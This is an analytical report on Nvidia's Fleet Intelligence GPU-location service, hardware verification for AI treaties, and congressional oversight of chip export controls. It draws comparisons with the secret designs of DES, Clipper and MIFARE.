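In December 2025, four months after its article on backdoors, Nvidia announced the monitoring service now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers who opted in would install an agent, a program that would run on their servers and send data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia said the agent could not change a GPU's settings, and promised to release its source code for "transparency and auditability". It also repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

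Nvidia's announcement of its monitoring software was mostly about heat, power use and faults. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Reuters reported that the software's location estimates would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an opt-in service was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

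Nvidia has since made the service harder to decline. It became generally available in May 2026. By early November, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to be official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, which by then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

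Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or said whether BIS will receive data outside its audits, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

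The new requirement only partly fits the distinction Nvidia drew in August 2025 between backdoors and acceptable software. A neocloud still installs the agent knowingly, so the agent is not a backdoor. But a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer decline it, and Nvidia had named both choice and user control as features of acceptable software. Some sellers seem willing to accept the requirement. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

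### Which parts are open

When Nvidia released the service in May 2026, it described the agent and some of the tools the agent uses as open source. Nvidia runs the rest, but some press accounts, including those by Martin and Jacobs, describe the whole service as open source.

| Part | What it does | Can a buyer read the code or design? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Collects data on the customer's server and sends it to Nvidia | Yes |
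| Cloud service | Stores the data and produces dashboards and reports | No |
| Attestation service | Checks each GPU's signed evidence and returns a pass or fail | No |
| Firmware | Controls the GPU from inside | No |
| Hardware | Runs the firmware and holds the signing key | No |

Nvidia published the agent's source code in 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. A buyer can therefore check what data the agent collects before installing it. The agent also has an offline mode that writes its data to local files, so an engineer can compare what it collects with the source code. It collects much more than a location check needs, including power use, memory use and how busy each GPU is. A cloud company might consider some of this data commercially sensitive.

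A buyer who has read all the agent's code may still not have read all the code that runs alongside it. According to an Nvidia installation guide, the packages the agent needs include a version of Nvidia's GPU management software with "proprietary" in its name.

The agent can also check whether anyone has tampered with a GPU:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings.
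2. The GPU signs these measurements using a certificate stored on the device.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail.

A pass shows that the GPU is running the firmware Nvidia released, but not what that firmware does. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in it, every GPU would still pass. The check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence could not have given China's regulator even this limited assurance.

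A buyer who reads the published code to look for backdoors has a high chance of finding a hidden function in the agent, but almost no chance of finding one in the firmware or the circuits. For those parts, q in the formula above is close to zero, so the buyer's suspicion should barely change.

### What an export auditor can establish

BIS instead wants to know whether the chips are where the owner says they are. Fleet Intelligence can now produce signed inventory reports for audits. According to Nvidia's documentation, a third party can use the signature to verify that Nvidia's service generated the report and that nobody altered it afterwards. But the signature does not prove that the data was accurate when the service received it, and the agent that supplies the data runs on the owner's computer. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, an auditor can at least combine the report with the integrity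 check to confirm that a genuine GPU responded.

The location itself is harder to audit. Customers used to create and name "compute zones", the groups that represent physical sites or cloud locations. The agent now assigns zones automatically, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, so an operator can no longer type in a site's name. Nvidia does not explain in the notes how the agent assigns a server to a zone. It also has not said precisely how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

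BIS would therefore have to trust Nvidia's estimate, inspect the closed part of the service or run timing checks from its own landmark servers. Trusting the estimate is uncomfortable because Nvidia earns money from the sales it would be checking. The American government thus has its own reason to inspect the code, even if it has no interest in showing it to foreign buyers.

### Devices that rival states must both trust

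Inspection matters most in proposals for international agreements on AI. A cloud company that dislikes an American location check can buy other chips. But under a treaty, each government would have to accept security devices in its own data centres and rely on similar devices in its rivals' data centres. Governments would probably not accept a secret design from a rival.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals might come to trust the security processor and tamper-proof enclosure proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Together, these would produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip had done. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip companies rush to release products before competitors, plan for weaker attackers than a hostile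 state, and often build security functions into the rest of a proprietary system. Their customers are also poorly equipped to judge the designs.

Components from non-profit, open-source projects, such as the hardware security designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, would avoid much of this. But a clever designer might hide a weakness in a published design, and people have suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states design some components together and justify each choice to one another. If an engineer could not justify a choice, the other side would know where to look for a weakness.

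Governments that cannot work together might use two processors instead. Each bloc would design and make one of them, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor would achieve little unless the other processor produced the same output. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be tolerable, for instance if it raised the security overhead from 5 to 10 percent.

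Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the processors' outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs. The two-processor arrangement also seems better at preventing secret cheating than sabotage, since either processor could lock the device by giving a wrong answer.

### Checking that the chip matches the design

Even a design that everyone trusts is only a document. The factory might make something else, by accident or on purpose. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from rival blocs watch production, and that laboratories test and photograph a random sample of finished devices in detail. If the laboratories examine a fraction s of the devices and n of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is

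1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The table uses their example of one device in a thousand. The last column assumes that a laboratory recognises a compromised device only half the time (an invented figure), which has the same effect as halving s.

| Compromised devices | Chance of detection if tests always work | Chance if tests work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
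| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Inspecting a sample of chips is a reasonable defence against a government that needs thousands of compromised chips to train a forbidden model in secret. It is almost useless if the government needs only one compromised device to steal a model, which Aarne and Petrie consider possible. They also suggest precautions such as assigning devices to customers at random and letting outside researchers attack randomly chosen samples.

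A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues gives the fullest account of how confident governments could be in verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It describes six "layers" of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

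The on-chip layer could show most clearly what the chips were doing, but it has severe security problems, partly because a government might have to rely on a supplier it does not trust. Until research advances, governments could probably also get around the separate equipment. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with much less preparation, but how much assurance would depend on how many people took part in the cheating and how loyal they were.

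Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design. Such a method would matter as much to an ordinary buyer as to a treaty inspector. Without it, a buyer can learn from an open design what the chip is supposed to do, but still has to trust the factory to have built it that way.

### If Beijing rejects the chips anyway

Inspection may not change China's position. CSIS predicts that Beijing will portray even limited tracking as American overreach and use it to justify investment in Chinese chipmakers, as it did with earlier export controls. A government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips has little reason to say it is satisfied with Nvidia's source code.

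The prediction is plausible, though there is little evidence from sales. In February 2026, two months after President Trump decided to allow such sales, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese reluctance might explain this, but so might slow American licensing.

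Even if the prediction is right, the buyers who matter most to a location check own data centres in places like Malaysia and Singapore, from which smugglers might divert chips to China. These owners decide whether to accept the software, and their governments often want to help prevent smuggling. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs to help prevent illegal re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Nvidia could meet that request by sharing customer records, without revealing anything about how its chips work.

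American allies can have doubts too. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over concerns that the United States could control it through embedded software. Cost and a wish for independence were also factors, so inspection alone might not have changed their minds. CSIS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology review chip security mechanisms with industry and allies before Congress requires them. A buyer who distrusts the American government might not be satisfied with an American agency's review, but would probably trust it more if allied engineers had examined the firmware themselves.

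## Why legislators and the public ask for open reporting

Legislators and voters need to know whether location checks are catching smugglers, what the checks cost, and how far chip companies influenced the rules. Advocates of open reporting worry that secrecy will hide all of this along with the technical details. A buyer can learn from source code what a check does, but not whether the checks are catching smugglers. If a mechanism fails and Commerce withholds the results, smugglers may not learn how to exploit the failure, but the public may keep paying for a policy that doesn't work.

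Congress relies heavily on reports because the Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking legislators, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have accepted for the defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act, would give Congress more say over changes to the rules, and legislators would need reliable information to use that power well.

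### The dispute over feasibility

In July 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other trade associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. They urged legislators to evaluate the proposed approaches with industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology before requiring any of them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, one of the signatories, went further in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026, in which its president, John Neuffer, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

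Nvidia is a member of that association. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different position in private. According to Infobae's account of the interview, Foster said they responded in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also said he had not asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

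This is weak evidence on its own, since it is one side's recollection of a conversation and comes from a supporter of the bill. Some other evidence is consistent with it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported in May 2025 that Google tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres. Nvidia has since decided to require its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, at many foreign cloud companies.

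But Foster and the association could both be right, because they may not have meant the same thing by "feasible". Writing a program that reports which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is fairly easy. Making a check that a dishonest owner cannot fool is harder, and running it on every exported chip without many false alarms is harder still. Nvidia's staff may have had the first task in mind, while Neuffer was objecting to a legal duty that might include all three. Since nobody wrote down the question or the answer, other legislators cannot tell which tasks each side meant.

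The associations want the technology validated at global scale first, but few companies would deploy it that widely unless required to. A limited trial with published results would give both sides evidence to debate besides each other's assurances.

Lobbying makes a written record more important. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a successful effort in 2025 to remove another measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Federal law requires lobbyists to report their spending and the bills they work on, but not what they tell legislators about a technology. A committee could therefore ask Nvidia to state in writing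 which mechanisms it can build, for which chips, how accurately and by what date. Nvidia could answer without revealing how the mechanisms work.

### What a public study could settle

In September 2026, CSET published an assessment that addressed part of this dispute by comparing the costs and benefits of timing checks and inspections. It favoured timing checks. Anyone who disagrees can challenge an assumption, such as the price of an inspection, and see whether the conclusion changes. A legislator can also compare the assessment with the study Avellar and Grunewald published two months earlier. If Commerce had put the same comparison in a classified annex, an exporter who thought the cost figures were wrong could not have corrected them.

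The CSET study is good evidence about which method to try first, but much weaker evidence about how well a particular product will work. That depends on how securely existing chips store their keys and how often honest data centres reply too late. Nvidia and its customers are best placed to measure both, and outsiders can only estimate them until someone publishes the measurements.

### What legislators can do with a classified annex

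A member of a committee that receives a classified annex can read it, question officials about it in closed session, ask for more work and vote accordingly, but cannot quote it in open debate. House members take an oath not to disclose classified information, and either chamber can discipline a member who discloses it.

Congressional rules mainly determine whether members can disclose classified information, since the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that this protection covered the reading. The two intelligence committees also have a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but the June 2026 amendment sends the chip reports to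 other committees.

Members of Congress who follow secrecy rules can end up giving warnings that the public cannot evaluate. In May 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

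Members cannot show the annex to outside engineers, which may matter even more for a technical subject like chip security. Suppose an annex describes a test in which a government laboratory fooled a location check at little cost. A legislator might want to ask a university hardware specialist whether the test was realistic, but could not if the specialist had no clearance. An expert at another government laboratory might have clearance but be reluctant to criticise colleagues.

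Defenders of confidentiality can reply that Congress has committees precisely so that a few members can oversee secrets on everyone's behalf. Recent events partly support them. On 2 December 2026, four legislators questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, under oath for more than nine hours, a day after they had interviewed Huang. According to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter had denied it. Teter also knew of no checks on H200 chips after Nvidia shipped them to China under licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. Nvidia would probably not have volunteered either fact in a public report. (Two days before the interview, the company had announced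 a new post of chief compliance officer, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.)

The public, however, knows only what the members chose to repeat about the interview, and their accounts differ. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Teter "knew all the answers", while Representative John Moolenaar complained of a failure to give clear answers on export compliance. Without a transcript, a reader cannot tell who is right. If the same facts had been in a classified annex, the members could not have discussed them publicly at all.

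Some legislators are also dissatisfied with what they have learned in private. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Banking Committee from January 2027, said in November that Nvidia's board still owed Congress answers about the company's compliance (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

### Licence records that committees made public

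Committees have more freedom to release information that is confidential but not classified, because section 1761(h) of ECRA lets them do so in the national interest. Mast used this power on 19 November 2026 to publish data on AI chip licences for China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the records show BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May, out of 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

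The applications also named two businesses that Mast calls fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses that month. Anyone with a business's name and address can do this kind of check without knowing anything about chip security.

The headline figure of 879,000 was easy to misread because approved chips have not necessarily been shipped. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* notes that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

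BIS made a similar complaint about an earlier release. In October 2021 the same committee voted to publish six months of licensing data at the request of Michael McCaul, then its top Republican, whose party was in the minority. The data covered 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers to the telecoms company Huawei, and 188 licences worth almost $42 billion for suppliers to the chipmaker SMIC. BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process", according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods* reports that Commerce also said exporters use only about half of all licences. Two thirds of the licences in the release were for goods that needed one only because the buyer was on a blacklist.

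McCaul released another batch in 2023, after becoming chair. It showed that in the first quarter of 2022 the government had approved 192 of 242 applications to supply blacklisted Chinese companies and denied 19, according to Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). It returned the other 31 without a decision. BIS again replied that most of the exports were low-technology items and that companies would not use many of the licences in full.

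BIS was right that readers could misunderstand these figures. But a snapshot is arbitrary mainly because nobody publishes the figures for other periods, and Commerce could have reduced the confusion by publishing the number of shipments and the type of goods every year in the same format.

### The 2025 law on licence reporting

Congress tried to make such reporting routine in U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which became law on 19 August 2025. Morrison Foerster (2025) describe it as a response to concerns in Congress about how little BIS disclosed about its licensing. The Secretary of Commerce must report every year, if funds are available, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The report has three parts:

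- For each licence application, it gives the applicant, the item, the user and the user's location, an estimated value, the decision and the date of submission.
- For each end-use check (a visit to see whether a buyer is using the goods as promised), it gives the date, place and result.
- It gives aggregate statistics on all the applications.

Section 1761(h) exempts the first two parts from public disclosure, but not the third. Only the committees receive the full report, but the Secretary must still leave out anything that might jeopardise an ongoing investigation.

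This division is sensible but has gaps. The law does not require anyone to publish the aggregate statistics, so a citizen might have to request them under FOIA. It also does not require reporting on how many of the approved goods the exporter shipped, which was the main uncertainty in November 2026.

More importantly for smuggling, the law covers only buyers that are both in arms-embargoed countries, such as China, and on one of two BIS lists. It doesn't cover a shell company in Malaysia, of the kind that smugglers often use. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent and Alibaba, isn't one of the two, so being on it does not by itself bring a company's licences into the annual report.

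The annual report's exclusion for investigations is hard to object to in principle, since a leak could warn a suspect, but it can also delay oversight of the investigators. Infobae cites a New York Times report that a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The transfer may have an innocent explanation, but if officials judged that the details could harm the case, they would have to keep them out of the annual report until the case ended.

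### How auditors publish sensitive findings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long reported on sensitive programmes. It asks the audited agency to identify sensitive passages, gives the full report to Congress, and often publishes a shorter version without those passages. The public version normally says that GAO has omitted material and describes that material in general terms. Readers therefore know that something was withheld, which they may not know when a report has a classified annex that nobody mentions.

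In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reported that Defense Department testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. In another test, testers found that engineers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. GAO did not name the weapons or describe the flaws in enough detail for anyone to exploit them, but the report still showed Congress and the public that the problem was widespread and that the department was slow to fix it.

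A similar report on chip security could state how many mechanisms the testers defeated and how many flaws remained unrepaired after a year. However, the audited agency has a large say in what counts as sensitive and might be tempted to apply that label to anything embarrassing. An auditor, unlike the public, can at least read the full text and challenge a doubtful claim of sensitivity.

### Figures that would show whether the checks work

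BIS already gives Congress some totals in public. At a February 2026 hearing, enforcement official David Peters said BIS had collected about $278 million in penalties and related payments in the previous fiscal year, compared with funding of about $191 million, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. These figures show that BIS is active, but they don't measure whether chips are staying where they should. The cases Peters highlighted involved Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment.

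The amount of smuggling remains in dispute. In May 2025, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Nine months later, Peters confirmed to Congress that it was happening. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 for the same years, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

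Location checks could narrow this range, but only if BIS publishes the right figures together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the checks cover a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 10,000. Of the diverted chips, 90 percent fail the checks, and 2 percent of the others fail because of slow networks.

| | Diverted | Where they should be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the check | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
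| Passed the check | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If BIS published only the 28,800 failures, readers might think there was almost three times as much smuggling as there really was. Only 31 percent of the failures are diversions. If half of honest chips failed, as IAPS feared might happen in some places, diversions would make up less than 2 percent of failures, and BIS would be unlikely to manage to investigate them all. At the February hearing, one legislator said BIS had 11 officers checking buyers abroad. BIS should therefore publish how many failures it investigated and how many turned out to be false alarms.

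These figures would still leave out the 1,000 diverted chips that passed. To estimate that number, inspectors could visit a random sample of passing chips. In a sample of 3,000, they would expect to find about three missing, since 3,000 × 1,000 / 971,200 is 3.1. They could then scale that up to estimate a total of roughly 1,000. But they might find one or six by chance, and smugglers tend to move many chips together, so BIS would need to sample many sites and publish the uncertainty.

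Readers also need a total to judge a coverage figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia says that tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries. If that means 20 million, the roughly 100,000 that Fleet Intelligence covers are about 0.5 percent of them, assuming both figures count the same kinds of GPU.

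None of these totals would help a smuggler much, but detailed versions might.

| Figure | What a reader could judge | How a detailed version might help a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | How much of the exported stock the checks reach | A list by site would show where there are no checks |
| Failed checks | How much follow-up work BIS has | Monthly counts by country could show whether a recent diversion raised an alarm |
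| False alarms | The burden on honest owners | A high rate for one chip model would offer a ready excuse |
| Cases opened | Whether BIS acts on alarms | A single case in a small country might alert its target |
| Diverted chips among those that passed | How much smuggling the checks miss | A breakdown by model would show which chips are easiest to divert |

For example, a smuggler who moved 500 chips out of one country in March could look up how many checks failed there in April. If none had, the smuggler would know that nobody had noticed and could do the same again. An annual total for all countries would not reveal this.

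The last figure in the table is the most useful for judging the policy and the hardest to publish safely, because smugglers can judge their odds from even an overall rate. In a comparable case in 2015, ABC News reported a leaked result showing that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department promptly reassigned the acting head of the screening agency. The figure did not reveal how the testers had done it, though it might have encouraged someone to try. BIS could reasonably hold back a result that bad while it arranged more inspections, but if it did so indefinitely, Congress might go on funding a check that hardly ever worked.

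BIS can publish these figures only if it collects the data, and the June 2026 amendment does not oblige the Secretary to require reports of failed checks. Without those reports, there may be no count of failures for Congress to request, even in an annex.

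## What happened when secret security designs were exposed

Governments and companies have put security devices into the hands of possible adversaries for decades, usually keeping part of the design secret. Where the secret later came out, we can ask what it was, how long it lasted, who found the weakness, whether anyone could repair it and what publication changed. The answers give some support to both disclosure and confidentiality.

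### A public cipher with secret reasons

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data in 1977. An IBM team had designed it around 1974 with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The government published the whole algorithm in the Federal Register, but the designers kept the reasons for their design choices secret.

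DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using eight fixed tables called S-boxes. The tables were public, but outsiders could not tell why the designers had chosen those values. Many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, eventually gave the reasons. Coppersmith had belonged to the IBM team, which by 1974 knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that works against many ciphers. The codebreaker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and compares the results. DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are pieces of two messages and k is a piece of the key, then

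(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the codebreaker knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. If a table nearly always turned one input difference into the same output difference, the codebreaker could predict the differences through all the rounds and use them to deduce the key.

The designers chose the tables to make such patterns unreliable. For any given difference between two inputs, a table's 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs, and the designers let no more than eight of those pairs produce the same output difference. A predicted pattern then has at most a 1/4 chance of holding through each table it involves. The designers also aimed to make every pattern involve an average of at least 1.6 tables a round, or about 19 tables over 12 rounds (an attacker can get around the other four). If we treat the tables as independent, the chance of a pattern holding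 through all 19 is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion. The best published version of the attack needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key.

According to Coppersmith, the team stayed silent after discussions with the NSA because explaining its design choices would have revealed the attack and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir independently rediscovered the attack, starting in 1988, and another researcher published a version in 1990. The technique had therefore stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, though Biham and Shamir put the period of secrecy at 18 years in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

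American codebreakers presumably benefited from the secrecy, but it left other designers unable to defend against an attack they had never heard of. In 1988 a researcher used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a four-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The secrecy also fed suspicion about DES that has continued after the cipher fell out of use. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie mentioned DES as one of two standards that were possible examples of deliberate weakening by the NSA.

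Coppersmith admits he has strong opinions about DES. But anyone can check the published tables against the criteria in his article, and outsiders had already worked out several of those criteria from the tables. His explanation therefore deserves more weight than a bare denial, such as Nvidia's about the H20.

The weakness that ended DES, its short 56-bit key, had been public all along. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, demonstrated a machine that could find a key by trying every possible one. Users could partly repair the weakness by encrypting each message three times under two keys.

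In the closest parallel for AI chips, a government laboratory would discover an attack on many kinds of chip, keep it secret, and still let Nvidia publish a mechanism that resists it. The history of DES suggests that this can work for many years, though buyers may assume that anything the designers leave unexplained hides a weakness.

### The Clipper chip and its five reviewers

Clipper, announced in April 1993, was an encryption chip designed to scramble telephone calls but let the government listen in when it had legal authority. At the start of a call, each chip sent an "access field" containing the call's key in a form that only the government could recover. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. Like a location check on an AI chip, this enforced the government's interests against the chip's own user.

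The NSA classified Skipjack, the Clipper chip's cipher, as Secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study it. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had helped design DES. The panel was not wholly independent, because another member was still working on AT&T's plans to use the chip in a telephone device. After two three-day meetings, the panel reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*).

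The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA computer, with help from NSA staff. Finally, they estimated how long it would take for trying every Skipjack key to become as cheap as trying every DES key was in 1993. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

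The panel concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked, but the government had other reasons to keep it secret. Foreign analysts might learn NSA design techniques from the cipher, and anyone who knew it could build a compatible device that left out the access field. Keeping the cipher secret therefore helped enforce the use of that field. A location check depends less on a secret design, because a device that follows the published protocol still cannot sign a challenge without the chip's secret key.

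Brickell and colleagues left the access field for a later report, and that field contained the weakness. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found it with the NSA's help. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that NSA staff briefed researchers at the laboratory, let them post a summary online, supplied prototype cards and agreed that he could publish the results.

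*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the chip's test for a valid access field was too weak. The test relied on a 16-bit checksum, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could search for a meaningless field that the other chip would accept, and the government would then be unable to recover the key. At 38 milliseconds a try, the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for setting up a telephone call but perhaps acceptable for email or stored files.

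Blaze did not need classified information. The government had disclosed the length of the checksum, and in January 1994, nine months after the announcement, someone on an internet discussion group had already suggested that it might be too short.

In a reply preserved in Ferguson's *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said the designers had known about the limitation from the start. NIST explained that they had 128 bits to work with. The call's key took 80 and the chip's identity number took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. Companies had originally opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the field could make the device hard to use. NIST added that a criminal would find it easier to use a different encryption product.

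If NIST was right, the designers already knew what Blaze reported. But legislators and buyers learned of a compromise that officials had made on their behalf, and could judge it. The Commerce Department may face similar choices, for example if it sets a generous time limit for a location check so that fewer honest data centres fail.

The repair was fairly easy because almost nobody had the product yet. NIST said the NSA had already put extra safeguards into the production cards. A longer checksum would have been more disruptive, but Blaze suggested a way to double its length without enlarging the field. The chip would send only 64 bits of the key, and the government would find the other 16 by trying possible values, which would add a few seconds to each wiretap.

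The New York Times put the finding on its front page, but the publicity probably did not cause Clipper to fail. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, though the paper may have hastened its end. Encryption software was becoming almost free, while Clipper required special hardware, and the government would have had to guard a growing database of everybody's keys. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip.

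The government gave up the secrecy of the cipher for practical reasons. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) announced that industry could now build software and smartcards compatible with the department's encryption cards. Schneier's *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) says that the NSA wanted a software version and could get one only by declassifying the cipher. While the cipher was secret, the NSA had to keep it in tamper-resistant hardware.

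NIST published Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported that after several hours' work they could break a version with 16 of its 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. In *Miss in the Middle Attacks on IDEA and Khufu*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir mention a later attack on 31 rounds. Neither attack broke the full cipher, so the panel's main judgement was correct. But outsiders had soon shown that the cipher's margin of safety was thin, which the panel's conclusions had not mentioned.

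### A billion cards that nobody could update

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card for public transport and building entry, made by the Dutch company NXP, formerly part of Philips. Transport operators set the keys and give the cards to passengers, some of whom may want to travel free, so a possible adversary holds the hardware, as with exported chips. NXP kept the card's cipher secret for 14 years while selling over a billion cards.

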